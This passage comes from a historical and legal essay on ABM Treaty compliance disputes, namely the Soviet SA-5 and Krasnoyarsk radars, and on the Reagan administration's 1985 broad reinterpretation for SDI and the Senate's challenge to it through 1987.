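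Robert Buchheim (1978) explained further points for the American side in *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, and Ustinov (1978) recorded the exemption for instruments in the same words for the Soviets in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*. The exemption now covered only radars "constructed and used only as instrumentation equipment", whereas in 1972 the Americans would have excused any radar being used as an instrument. An SA-5 radar could no longer qualify, however its crew used it, because the Soviets had built it for air defense.

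Buchheim also recorded that a radar was not tracking a missile merely because the missile passed through its field of view. This sensibly protected the many radars used for other purposes, but it relied on a distinction that outsiders would struggle to observe. If doubt arose over whether a radar had been tracking a missile, the governments would take the question back to the Commission.

The Soviets went on using air-defense radars at Sary Shagan in somewhat different ways, and the Americans complained again. In the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding*, signed on 6 June 1985, the two sides gave up trying to judge what a radar was doing. They agreed not to launch a strategic missile toward a test range, or an ABM interceptor from it, while air-defense components there were operating. The only exception was when a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared unexpectedly.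 A country that kept its air defenses running for that reason had to notify the other within thirty days and describe what had happened.

The air-defense radar at Sary Shagan would fare differently under each set of rules:

| What the air-defense radar does | US criteria, 1972 | Agreed Statement, 1978 | Common Understanding, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the warhead while an ABM radar guides an interceptor | Tested in an ABM mode, unless used for range safety or instrumentation | Tested in an ABM mode | Banned |
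| Tracks the warhead with no interceptor in flight | Tested in an ABM mode, with the same exemption | Not tested in an ABM mode, but banned if used as an instrument | Banned |
| Operates while the warhead passes through its field of view, with no interceptor in flight | Depends on whether it "makes measurements" | Not tested in an ABM mode | Banned |

The 1985 rule was easier to check because it depended on whether a radar was on, and a working radar emits detectable signals. The rule also banned some harmless activity, but this was a small burden because the two sides could switch off their air-defense radars during a test.

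In 1985, Reagan's secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, claimed that the Commission had never resolved a significant compliance issue and called it "an Orwellian memory-hole". But in 1982 the same administration had reported that, in every case the United States had raised there, the Soviets had either stopped the activity or given information that eased American concern. The SA-5 case supports the 1982 report, though the process was slow. About eleven years passed between the first sightings and a rule that did not depend on a radar's purpose, and the Americans never learned what the original operations were for. In February 1990, American officials still reported the Soviet practice as a probable violation of the treaty, though they acknowledged that they knew of no violations of the 1978 definition.

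### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In mid-1983, American intelligence discovered a very large radar under construction in central Siberia, north of Krasnoyarsk. It was a phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can therefore follow many objects at once. Such radars are the most useful kind for missile defense. Large ones take years to build, so they would probably be the first sign that a country wanted a nationwide defense.

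The treaty could not ban large radars outright, because both countries needed them to warn of attack. Article VI instead required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country, facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles but covers little of the territory that interceptors would defend, and an attacker can destroy it early. Agreed Statement F also capped the "potential" of phased-array radars at three million. Potential was the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna's area in square meters, so a radar emitting 10,000 watts through a 300-square-meter antenna would just reach the cap. A country could exceed the cap only at its permitted missile defense sites and test ranges, for early warning under Article VI, or for tracking objects in space and verifying treaties.

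The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 740 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Siberia. An early-warning radar with that location and direction was plainly illegal. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, and Statement F allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. So even though the violation was a physical structure, the argument was again about purpose.

The Americans had much better evidence about the Krasnoyarsk radar than they'd had about the SA-5. Analysts could observe the SA-5 radar's activity only while it was operating, but they could study the Krasnoyarsk buildings for years. The radar resembled eight others that the Soviets were building or operating for early warning. Its antennas were tilted at the right angle to detect missiles coming over the horizon, and it filled a large gap in the Soviet warning network. Nobody could offer a convincing reason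 to put a space-tracking radar of that design there.

The evidence that the Soviets were preparing a nationwide defense was weaker. In September 1987, they let a group from the US Congress inspect the site. The visitors found unfinished, shoddy buildings with ordinary windows and an outside power supply, none of which would last long in a nuclear war. The radar operated at around 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of the frequency of modern ABM radars, so it would track less accurately and be easier for nuclear bursts to blind. Anthony Battista, a technical expert in the group, said it would be an early-warning radar and "not a very good one, either". The Soviets had probably chosen the site to save money, since closing the gap in their radar coverage legally would have required one or even two radars in the far northeast, a long way from major transport routes.

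Getting rid of the radar took much longer than stopping the SA-5 operations. The Soviets could end those operations by switching off a radar, but removing this one meant abandoning a huge building and a story they had told for years. They also tried to get something in return, offering in October 1985 to stop construction if the Americans gave up two early-warning radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England, which the Soviets considered illegal. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, halted the work in October 1987 without a deal. In July 1988, Soviet negotiators offered to remove the equipment if the United States would abide by the treaty's narrow interpretation, which the Reagan administration had by then disputed.

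The Americans refused to trade. Some officials wanted to repudiate the treaty over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the administration stayed in and kept demanding that the Soviets dismantle it completely. Both houses of Congress, which agreed on little else about missile defense, voted almost unanimously to call the radar a violation. At the August 1988 treaty review, the Soviets proposed clarifying the limits on large radars, but the Americans would not consider it until the Krasnoyarsk dispute was settled. Washington had instructed its delegates to keep the conference to a week and to avoid new constraints, according to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*.

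In September 1989, the Soviets agreed unconditionally to dismantle the radar. The next month, their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was, "to put it bluntly, a violation of the ABM Treaty". Other Soviet officials said that the military had started building it before top leaders fully understood the legal problem. The Americans insisted on a demolition thorough enough that rebuilding the radar would take years, and the Soviets took the structure down over the next few years.

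## The broad interpretation of 1985 and the case for and against it

On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". In the address, which *Legal Aspects of the Strategic Defense Initiative* excerpts, he announced a research and development program to end the threat from strategic missiles and promised to keep it consistent with the ABM Treaty. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". Many of the weapons its planners had in mind would work only from space, and Article V banned developing and testing space-based defenses as well as deploying them.

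### Why SDI needed weapons in space

The planners hoped to attack missiles in every phase of flight, starting with the boost phase, when the main rocket is still burning. A missile in that phase has a bright flame and is a single target, since it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But the phase is short and takes place far from the country under attack, so an interceptor on American soil could not get there in time. The weapons, or at least the mirrors that redirected a laser beam from the ground, would have to be in orbit.

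Irish (1986), in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, lists candidate technologies including chemical and X-ray lasers, particle beams, homing interceptors and electromagnetic guns. Under the definition Gerard Smith gave the Senate in 1972, American scientists could study all of these in the laboratory but could not field-test any space-based version. Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper, complained that this made experiments unrealistic. For instance, a sensor in space could observe objects in orbit but could not track a rising ballistic missile so that a weapon could intercept it.

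SDI was still some years from conflicting with the treaty. Its director told a Senate subcommittee in 1985 that the first decisions to go beyond research would probably come in 1991. Irish suggests that the Pentagon raised the issue early because Reagan was due to meet Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva that November and might promise to confine SDI to research. A letter that leaked just before the meeting supports this. In it, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged Reagan to reject any limit on SDI based on "a narrow and, I believe, wrong interpretation" of the treaty.

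### The announcement and the partial retreat

Supporters of SDI had been arguing for months that the treaty left room for space tests. In April 1985, the Heritage Foundation called the text "ambiguous" on SDI technologies but conceded that some remarks by American officials supported a more restrictive view. According to Irish, the government's new interpretation came from the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. Philip Kunsberg, another Pentagon official, said he was astonished by "the rather large gap" between the treaty's text and what people attributed to it.

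On 3 October, six former secretaries of defense urged both governments to avoid anything that would undermine the treaty. The next day, a group of senior officials chaired by Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, met in private and adopted the new interpretation. McFarlane announced it on television on 6 October, saying that the treaty "approved and authorized" developing and testing defenses based on new physical concepts and ruled out only deploying them. Harbour (1989) notes in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* that the announcement surprised George Shultz, the secretary of state, and that the public record does not show whether McFarlane had cleared it with Reagan.

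Nitze, by then an arms control adviser to Reagan and Shultz, urged caution the next day in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*. He told McFarlane that the law was ambiguous, but that the administration had until then given Congress and the allies the narrow interpretation. He also saw no immediate use for the broad one. SDI's planners wanted $26 billion over five years, and the narrow interpretation allowed all the work they planned, even if Congress funded it in full.

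Reagan met his advisers on 11 October. McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told him that the new interpretation "came to light" as officials explored how far SDI research could go. The briefing charts, preserved in the CIA's *National Security Policy Group Meeting* (1985), included the European allies' view that the treaty should survive. They also misquoted Agreed Statement D, the 1972 text on future kinds of missile defense. The statement refers to "the obligation not to deploy ABM systems" except as Article III permits, but the charts had "objective" in place of "obligation". There is no sign that the error affected the decision. The difference matters because an obligation, unlike an objective, needs a source in the treaty, and much of the later legal argument was about what that source was.

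Irish cites press reports of a "knock down, drag out meeting" at which Shultz hinted that he might resign. Handwritten notes of the meeting survive, but State Department historians found no minutes, according to the department's document index, *SDI and Strategic Modernization*. In a directive issued the same day, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), Reagan judged the broader interpretation "fully justified" but kept SDI within the restrictive one for as long as the program received the support it needed. The exact location of the boundary was therefore "moot". Shultz (1985) announced this position in San Francisco on 14 October to an assembly of legislators from NATO countries.

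Perle soon said that the restraint was temporary. He also accepted that the Soviets were now free to develop and test exotic defenses, but they showed no interest in this freedom. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, called the reinterpretation a "deliberate deceit" in *Pravda* on 19 October.

### Sofaer's case

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the broad interpretation before Congress and in a 1986 article in the *Harvard Law Review*. He began with the phrase "currently consisting of", which links Article II's description of what an ABM system does to its list of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. In a passage that Harbour quotes, Sofaer read the definition as covering only a system that serves that function and also "consists of the type of components that existed 'currently'". A laser that shot down missiles would meet the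 first condition but not the second.

The text gives this reading some support. The second paragraph of Article II refers to "the ABM system components listed in paragraph 1", as if the list were complete. Irish, a law professor who worked from the public record, observed that the drafters could have written "including" if they had wanted only to give examples. They could also have left out the list, since a definition by function alone would have covered new technology more clearly.

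Sofaer's second argument came from Agreed Statement D, which refers to new kinds of ABM system being "created in the future". Nitze reported that both governments took "create" to include research, development and testing. If so, the statement seems to imply that a country may develop and test a future system and needs the other's consent only to deploy it.

The narrow interpretation would also make Statement D redundant. If "ABM systems" already included lasers, then Article III already banned their deployment at fixed sites and Article V banned mobile ones altogether. Lawyers are reluctant to read a provision in a way that makes it redundant. Holmes and Weinrod add that the drafters knew how to restrict testing, since they did so expressly in Article V and Agreed Statement E, but not in Statement D.

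Sofaer's third argument was that the Soviets had never agreed to the strict limits on future systems that the American negotiators wanted. The secret record showed the Soviets resisting them. In Sofaer's view, the Americans "failed to obtain the ban they sought" and could never have enforced it. He told a House subcommittee that treaties bind only so far as they "create mutual rights and duties". By that reasoning, the United States kept its right to test a laser in orbit if the Soviets had never given up theirs.

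Irish shows that an outsider could find this persuasive. He thought that the main text, read alone, probably favored the narrow interpretation, because a permanent treaty meant to restrain the arms race could hardly ignore new technology. When he also considered Statement D, he found the broad interpretation "more plausible". But he wrote in the spring of 1986, when the negotiating record was still secret.

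### What "ABM system" means

Abram and Antonia Chayes, Raymond Garthoff, John Rhinelander and Sam Nunn rejected Sofaer's conclusion. They held that Article II defines an ABM system by function alone, and that the article's list of components only describes the hardware of 1972.

Harbour defends this on grammatical grounds. In English, a phrase that follows a comma, as "currently consisting of" does, normally adds information without narrowing what comes before. But the comma is weak evidence, because the Russian text is equally authoritative and Russian requires a comma before such a phrase whether or not it narrows the meaning.

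The word "currently" is better evidence. Rhinelander and a co-author, James Rubin, pointed out that the drafters would not have needed it if the list were permanent. Suppose a town's rules define its choir as "the group that sings at civic events, currently consisting of ten women and six men". If the group had eight women and eight men next year, it would still be the choir. Sofaer had to read "currently" as freezing the definition in 1972, although the word usually implies that things may change.

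Statement D is stronger evidence against his reading because it refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles" and to their "components". If an ABM system had to consist of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, a system that used lasers in their place could not be an ABM system. So the broad interpretation depends most on a provision that uses "ABM system" in a sense the interpretation rules out.

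### What Agreed Statement D was for

Statement D was meant to enforce an obligation in Article III. Under the broad interpretation, Article III covers only the technology of 1972, so it contains no obligation about lasers for Statement D to enforce. Under the narrow interpretation, Article III already bans new kinds of defense, and Statement D explains how the two countries could lift that ban.

The reference to Article III also explains the word "created". Article III covers fixed, land-based defenses, which each country could lawfully develop and test with any technology. A future system could therefore be "created" at a test range without breaking the treaty. The two governments would then have to decide whether to allow it at a permitted site. The word also doesn't suggest a right to create mobile systems, because the Russian text of Article V uses the same verb, "create", in its ban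 on them.

A CIA translation, *Osolapov Rejects Reagan Offer to Share SDI*, gives a similar Soviet account of Statement D. In this account, new kinds of defense could not be deployed outside the authorized areas, and could be deployed inside them only after consultations and an amendment. The account dates from a time when SDI was already in dispute, so it is weak evidence of what the Soviets thought in 1972, but it shows that they too could explain Statement D without the broad interpretation.

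The charge of redundancy is partly fair, because on the narrow interpretation Statement D repeats a prohibition in Article III. But the statement also supplies a test that the articles lack, "capable of substituting for", which separates components from adjuncts. And the negotiators settled the statement before they agreed on the final wording of Article III, so it was not redundant when they wrote it. Some overlap would not be unusual, since even Irish thought that two of the treaty's seven agreed statements mainly interpreted its articles.

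Rhinelander's explanation also had a gap. He told the Senate that Statement D interprets only Article III, but also that its references to other physical principles applied equally to Article V. He admitted that the wording "could be clearer" and that the Americans had never sought an agreed statement confirming that Article V covered exotic technology. Irish found this explanation inconsistent. But the missing statement matters only if Article V is unclear without it, and Article V bans mobile "ABM systems or components" with no exception for new kinds.

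By 1987 Sofaer had made a concession that was hard to reconcile with his own position. In a new study of the negotiating record, he wrote that the parties believed Articles I, II and III together expressed their intention "to bar deployment" of all devices based on other physical principles. They could have believed this only if they thought "ABM systems" in those articles included future ones. Article V uses the same term, so Sofaer would have had to show that the negotiators gave it a narrower meaning there. The record suggests they did not, since Viktor Karpov had accepted in September 1971 that the ban on mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components".

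Sofaer replied that Karpov might have meant only better versions of existing hardware, such as faster interceptors. That is a strained reading of "any type", and it does not fit the Soviet objections, which were to the proposed limits on future defenses at fixed sites. Sofaer had treated resistance to that proposal as resistance to both American proposals.

### What the broad interpretation would have allowed

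Both sides in the dispute agreed that research was unrestricted and that the treaty forbade either country to deploy a new kind of missile defense without the other's consent. They disagreed about development and testing.

| Basing and technology | Development and testing, narrow interpretation | Development and testing, broad interpretation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, 1972 technology | Allowed, with field tests only at agreed ranges | Same | Allowed at the permitted site, within limits |
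| Fixed on land, future technology | Allowed, with field tests only at agreed ranges | Allowed anywhere | Banned unless both sides agreed |
| Mobile, 1972 technology | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Mobile, future technology | Banned | Allowed anywhere | Banned, though on the broad interpretation only by Statement D |

The second row changes because Article IV, which confines tests to agreed ranges, also applies to "ABM systems or their components". If lasers were not ABM systems, a country could test them wherever it liked and in any number.

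The broad interpretation would have left little of the ban on deploying weapons in orbit. An interceptor at a test range in New Mexico cannot defend Chicago, but a laser in orbit passes over much of the world even if its owners call it a test model. A country could have launched twenty of these lasers as an experiment and had most of a working defense. The negotiators had banned testing mobile systems to prevent this kind of breakout, so the broad interpretation would have defeated the purpose of Article V for the technologies where it was most likely to be needed.

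The broad interpretation would have done little for SDI's early plans. The space weapon closest to readiness was a "kinetic" one, a small rocket that would find a missile by its heat and destroy it by the force of collision, without an explosive warhead. This was plainly an interceptor missile, and the treaty banned space-based interceptor missiles under either interpretation.

Holmes and Weinrod argued that infrared guidance and destruction by impact made these rockets different enough from the radar-guided nuclear interceptors of 1972 to count as "other physical principles". But the United States had studied space-based interceptors more than a decade before the treaty, and during the negotiations it was working on infrared-guided interceptors that would destroy warheads by collision. Nitze supported the broad interpretation but rejected this argument because the negotiators had understood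 the physics.

Pentagon officials then proposed that a whole system should count as new if any part of it was new. Under that rule, a country could have tested ordinary interceptors in space by adding one laser to the experiment. Nitze rejected this proposal as well.

In *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Weinberger to the President's Assistant*, Weinberger conceded that both interpretations would prohibit testing kinetic weapons in space if those weapons did not use other physical principles. Kinetic weapons were the space weapons the government could have tested soonest, but more than two years after McFarlane's announcement it still had no legal opinion covering them. The National Security Council staff ordered one on 4 December 1987. In *Memorandum From the Legal Advisor of the Department of State*, Sofaer warned Shultz to expect "a major controversy" if the administration asked Congress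 to pay for testing these weapons in space.

### The order of evidence

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to settle disputes over a treaty's meaning. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its provisions as customary law. Article 31 begins with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, in their context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context includes agreements that the parties made when they concluded the treaty, so opponents of the broad interpretation could not dismiss Statement D. An interpreter must also consider the parties' later practice if it shows that they agreed on the meaning. Under Article 32, the interpreter can then use the record of the negotiations, but only to confirm the result or resolve any remaining doubt.

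Nitze saw a danger in reading Agreed Statement D in isolation. In his memorandum, he reminded McFarlane that the American case against the Krasnoyarsk radar depended on reading Agreed Statement F, which exempted space-tracking radars, as part of the whole treaty. Reading Statement D alone would mean using the method that supported the Soviet excuse for the radar.

The administration took the evidence in nearly the reverse order. It relied mainly on the negotiating record and adopted the broad interpretation before it had studied the parties' later practice. More than a year later, a White House official asked whether Reagan could now put the interpretation into effect. Sofaer answered in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State* that the work needed for a final decision was "substantially advanced" but not complete.

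The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* record Weinberger asking Reagan to restructure SDI at once to follow the "LCI", or "legally correct interpretation", as officials called the broad interpretation. In *National Security Decision Directive 261*, Reagan instead gave Sofaer until 30 April 1987 to finish his work. Sofaer's study of later practice took longer, appearing almost two years after the announcement.

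### What the two governments did and said, 1972–1985

American practice consistently followed the narrow interpretation. Each year the president sent Congress Arms Control Impact Statements, which explained how weapons programs fitted with the country's agreements. These gave the narrow interpretation from fiscal year 1979 through fiscal year 1985. The 1985 statement applied the ban on developing and testing space-based defenses to directed-energy weapons "or any other technology". Sofaer acknowledged that the United States had also kept to the narrow interpretation in its dealings with the Soviets from 1973 to 1985.

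These statements are especially credible because the government was describing limits on its own programs and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. In his directive of October 1985, Reagan tried to discount the original American position as "unilateral assertions" that the Soviets had not shared, which made the Soviet record crucial.

Supporters of the broad interpretation relied on a 1972 remark by Grechko, the Soviet defense minister, about "research and experimental work." But Grechko did not mention exotic technology. American officials had also told the Senate that missile defense research would continue, and nobody took them to mean that the United States could test lasers in space.

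Karpov's 1976 remark about the word "currently" is more specific. He and Ralph Earle, an American negotiator, were discussing how a new treaty on offensive weapons could cover future designs of multiple-warhead missiles. Earle suggested using "currently" again. Karpov replied that the word suited the ABM Treaty "because of the unlimited duration" but was unnecessary in an agreement that would expire after a few years. His answer makes sense only if "currently" was there to let the definition cover later technology. The remark therefore bears directly on Sofaer's argument about Article II, but it does not settle the whole dispute, because Karpov was not discussing lasers or tests.

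Soviet officials became much more explicit once SDI existed. In April 1983, Colonel-General Nikolai Chervov of the general staff said that Article V banned space-based defenses using lasers, microwaves and beam weapons. Early in 1985, the chief Soviet representative on the Standing Consultative Commission reportedly told the Americans the same thing. On 4 June 1985, four months before McFarlane's announcement, Akhromeyev published a long analysis of the treaty in *Pravda*. He attacked the claim that the treaty "virtually encouraged" the development of exotic defenses, and argued that Article II covered SDI's weapons because they had the same purpose as the interceptors listed there.

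The Soviets wanted to stop SDI, so these statements were self-serving and would be weak evidence of what Soviet negotiators had intended in 1972. But a government that publicly insists on a restriction also makes it hard to claim an exemption for itself, and the Soviets had their own laser programs. Sofaer asserted that the Soviets began stating the restrictive interpretation only after October 1985, and Irish also thought they had not spoken publicly on the subject until recently. But Chervov and Akhromeyev had both publicly stated that interpretation before the United States changed its position.

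The lack of Soviet tests in space is weaker evidence. Sofaer accepted that there was no evidence of the Soviets breaking the narrow interpretation, but they may have had nothing ready to test. In 1985 the CIA thought they were unlikely to test a prototype space-based particle beam before 2000. American restraint has the same weakness as evidence, because most of SDI's exotic weapons were also years from a test in space.

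### Nitze and the other negotiators

Nitze was the only senior American negotiator of the treaty to support the broad interpretation. He had supported the narrow interpretation during the talks, in letters in 1977 and in speeches as late as May 1985, but changed his mind that September or October. The change was surprising because, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, he had doubts about SDI, was proud of his part in the ABM Treaty and wanted to preserve it.

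Nitze's memorandum of 7 October was more guarded than Reagan's directive four days later. He reported that lawyers disagreed. He thought the record showed that the Soviets had accepted limits on future systems only reluctantly, and had not bound themselves to anything beyond the articles and the understandings they had agreed to in writing. That principle is sound, but it does not settle the dispute, because Article V is one of those articles and the disagreement is over what it means.

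Sofaer consulted none of the other American negotiators before reaching his conclusion. In March 1987, eight members of the delegation, among them Smith, Garthoff, Rhinelander and Harold Brown, a former secretary of defense, declared that the treaty banned developing and testing all mobile defenses, whatever their technology. One might discount their view because they were defending their own work, but it is harder to discount that of William Sims, the lawyer who had compiled and analyzed the negotiating record for Sofaer and found it "compelling in its support of the narrow interpretation".

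Sofaer was right that Statement D is awkward and that the Americans could have asked for a plainer text. Irish's verdict shows that the statement could mislead a careful reader who had not seen the secret record. But the argument from Article II fails because of the wording of Statement D, and Sofaer himself conceded that the parties thought Articles I to III covered future systems. The remaining complaint was about reciprocity. In 1987 Shultz said the narrow interpretation meant "tying our hands while our adversary's hands are not tied at all".

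If that had been the real difficulty, the administration could have asked the Soviets to sign a statement confirming the narrow interpretation. They would very probably have agreed, since in July 1988 they offered to remove the equipment from the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States promised to abide by that interpretation.

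## The Senate's fight over who may reinterpret a treaty, 1986–1989

The administration's case for the broad interpretation depended on what the Soviets had agreed to in 1972. But under the Constitution, a president can make a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate had approved the ABM Treaty after Nixon's officials explained it. If those officials had said the treaty banned testing lasers in space, Reagan was claiming a right to discard an explanation that had helped win the Senate's consent.

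In November 1986, Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations warned in *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* that this would let future presidents tell the Senate whatever it wanted to hear and later adopt whatever interpretation suited them. He also thought that such a large change amounted to an amendment, which would need the Senate's consent.

### What the Senate heard in 1972

When Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate, the executive branch's formal analysis described Article II as defining an ABM system "in terms of its function". On the first day of hearings, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird was asked about the case that would matter most in 1985, whether the treaty would prohibit developing space-based lasers to attack missiles in the boost phase. Laird replied in writing that it prohibited developing, testing or deploying ABM systems in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile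 land platforms. He added that there were "no restrictions on the development of lasers for fixed, land-based ABM systems". Laird would hardly have singled out fixed lasers as unrestricted if mobile ones were unrestricted too.

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, later questioned John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering. Jackson asked whether the treaty would stop the development of land-based lasers, and Foster said it would not. Jackson then said of mobile systems that "you can't develop, you can't test, and finally, you can't deploy" them. After further discussion, Foster replied that the United States could develop and test future systems "which are fixed and land-based", up to the point of deployment.

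At another hearing, Jackson and several generals discussed how to verify the limits on developing and testing laser weapons, taking for granted that such limits existed. General Bruce Palmer, the acting Army chief of staff, said the military chiefs had known and accepted that futuristic systems would have to be fixed and land-based. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, complained that Article V would prohibit "the development and testing of a laser-type system based in space".

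Other parts of the record were less explicit. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, told senators that the treaty prohibited deploying future systems, but did not say whether it limited testing them. The Foreign Relations Committee's report of July 1972 also mentioned only deployment. These statements are compatible with Laird's answer, and nobody has found an official who told the Senate that the United States could test lasers in space. In April 1988 Nixon said that his administration had presented "what we call the 'narrow' interpretation" to the Senate. He was speaking only of what senators had heard, so his remark did not address Sofaer's argument about what the Soviets had accepted.

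### Sofaer's retreat and Nunn's studies

Sofaer at first claimed that the 1972 proceedings gave "fairly consistent support for the broader interpretation". The claim was easy to check because most of the hearings were public. His early studies had left out Laird's answer.

*The Treaty Power*, by Joseph Biden and John Ritch, describes how the claim collapsed. Biden, then chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, was one of Sofaer's main opponents, and Ritch worked for the Foreign Relations Committee, but they quote Sofaer directly. On 9 March 1987, Sofaer wrote to Senator Sam Nunn that his 1985 analysis "did not provide a complete portrayal of the ratification proceedings" and that he had not reviewed the material personally. He blamed "young lawyers" on his staff. When Biden pressed him at a hearing, he answered that "mistakes like this do happen". He also withdrew the corresponding part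 of his *Harvard Law Review* article, and from then on claimed only that the ratification record was ambiguous.

Senators could not check Sofaer's account of the negotiations in the same way, because the negotiating papers were secret and the administration at first refused to hand them over. Sofaer cited George Washington's refusal to give Congress the papers on the Jay Treaty, a 1794 agreement with Britain. But Washington had refused only the House of Representatives and had given the papers to the Senate, as Sofaer had written in a book on the Constitution and foreign affairs.

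Frye credits Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and William Cohen, a Maine Republican, with getting the papers, with help from the senior senators of both parties on the Foreign Relations Committee. In August 1986, Reagan agreed to give the Senate access after an amendment to compel him passed.

The papers were hard to use. In The New York Review of Books in February 1988, a senator who had worked on the dispute described them as mostly American memoranda, in no particular order and with unexplained gaps. Negotiators had written the memoranda from memory hours or days after a conversation and never shown them to the Soviets. The Senate kept the papers in a special office, and only a few staff members had clearance to read them.

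Nunn became chairman of the Armed Services Committee in 1987 and began publishing his findings on 11 March. He examined the Senate's proceedings, the two governments' later conduct and the secret negotiating record, and concluded that Sofaer was in "serious error" about all three. He found that Nixon's officials had presented the narrow interpretation to the Senate, that both governments had then followed it, and that the negotiating record showed the Soviets had accepted it.

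Sofaer issued a new three-part study that year, the last part on later practice. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*, Smith complained that it took "113 pages to explain very few lines of a treaty" and cited no explicit American or Soviet statement against the narrow interpretation.

The senator in the *New York Review* thought that Nunn and Sofaer were both wrong to rely on the secret negotiating record, since one side's private notes cannot prove what both sides agreed. That is a fair warning, but Nunn had to read the record to answer Sofaer's claims about it, and his argument about the Senate's proceedings did not depend on it.

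### The Sofaer doctrine

Once Sofaer could no longer say that the Senate had heard the broad interpretation, he relied more heavily on a constitutional argument. He held that a president could depart from what the executive branch had told the Senate about a treaty's meaning, unless its explanations met strict conditions. His opponents called this the "Sofaer doctrine". Arthur Culvahouse, the White House counsel, stated the conditions most clearly in a letter of 1988. An explanation would bind the president only if:

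- the executive branch had "authoritatively communicated" it to the Senate;
- it was "clearly intended"; and
- the Senate had "generally understood and relied upon" it in consenting to the treaty.

Laird's answer arguably met the first two conditions. He was the secretary of defense, and he was answering a question about this very point in writing. The third condition was much harder to meet, because it required evidence of why senators had voted as they did.

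The Republican staff of the Foreign Relations Committee argued that there was no such evidence. McConnell (1987), *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, put a summary of their study into the *Congressional Record*. The staff found that only two of the 88 senators who voted for the treaty had mentioned future systems in the floor debate, and that they disagreed. Hiram Fong of Hawaii thought the treaty allowed research and development on such systems. Strom Thurmond of South Carolina thought it barred developing new kinds of defense, such as lasers, but voted for it anyway. There was so little debate that the majority leader, Mike Mansfield, complained that senators might have to "twiddle our thumbs" until the time ran out.

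The staff also argued that the Senate can act only as a body. Its rules allowed it to attach an interpretation to its resolution of consent, and Nixon would then have had to communicate that interpretation to the Soviets, but the Senate passed the resolution with no conditions. By this reasoning, a witness's answer to a committee was at most supplementary evidence of what the treaty meant. The staff gave Laird and Foster less weight than Rogers and Smith, who had authority to negotiate for the United States and had spoken only of a ban on deployment.

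These points reflected a concern about reciprocity. The Soviets had taken no part in the Senate's hearings, and in September 1972 Vasily Kuznetsov, their first deputy foreign minister, had said that the agreements needed no "far-fetched interpretations or conditions" of the sort he accused some Americans of proposing. If the hearings bound the president but not the Soviets, the United States might have to obey a stricter treaty than its rival did. The senator in the *New York Review* asked Nunn what would happen if secret papers showed that a president had misled the Senate about what the other country had accepted. Nunn conceded that it would be "a first-class royal mess".

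That problem would have arisen only if the Soviets had accepted less than the Senate was told, and the evidence is that they had accepted the ban on mobile systems of every kind. The argument about reliance also has weaknesses. The staff counted only floor speeches, which left out Jackson, who had established the point in committee and who, according to Frye, reluctantly voted for the treaty on that understanding. Thurmond's vote is also poor evidence for the broad interpretation, because a senator who accepts a treaty despite a restriction has still consented to the restriction.

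Nunn's main objection was that if only formal conditions were safe from reinterpretation, senators would have to write every important explanation into the resolution of consent, and "treaties so laden would sink under their own weight".

Both sides cited Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of the Constitution and foreign relations. The Republican staff quoted his 1972 book, which denied the Senate any "authoritative voice in interpreting a treaty" after ratification. In 1987 Henkin told senators that a president could make a treaty only with the meaning the Senate had understood when it consented. The two statements are consistent, because Henkin held that the Senate could not reinterpret a treaty later but that its understanding at the time of the vote was part of what it had approved.

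The Justice Department gave Sofaer only partial support. Its *Relevance of Senate Ratification History to Treaty Interpretation* (1987), which he received that April, treats a treaty as mainly a contract between nations, whose meaning depends first on the text and then on what the parties told each other. It says that in all but the most unusual cases, the Senate's record does not settle a treaty's meaning, and that remarks by individual senators deserve little weight unless the executive branch confirmed them.

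However, the department also held that the record "cannot be ignored" and that the executive's own statements should count most, since the president is in effect the treaty's drafter. The statements that hurt Sofaer's case came from Laird and Foster, who were speaking for the executive branch.

### Control through the budget

Biden introduced a resolution in March 1987 declaring that only the narrow interpretation was valid. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in September and called the reinterpretation "the most flagrant abuse of the Constitution's treaty power in 200 years". But the full Senate never voted on the resolution, and its legal force would have been doubtful. The Republican staff and the Justice Department cited a 1901 case in which the Supreme Court gave no legal weight to a resolution passed after the Senate had consented to a treaty.

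Congress could also refuse to pay for the tests, which was a surer method. In early 1987, press leaks suggested that the administration was leaning toward conducting tests that the narrow interpretation prohibited and deploying part of a defense early. Nunn warned Reagan that this would provoke "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". He and Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, then sponsored an amendment to the annual defense bill that would bar such tests unless Congress approved them.

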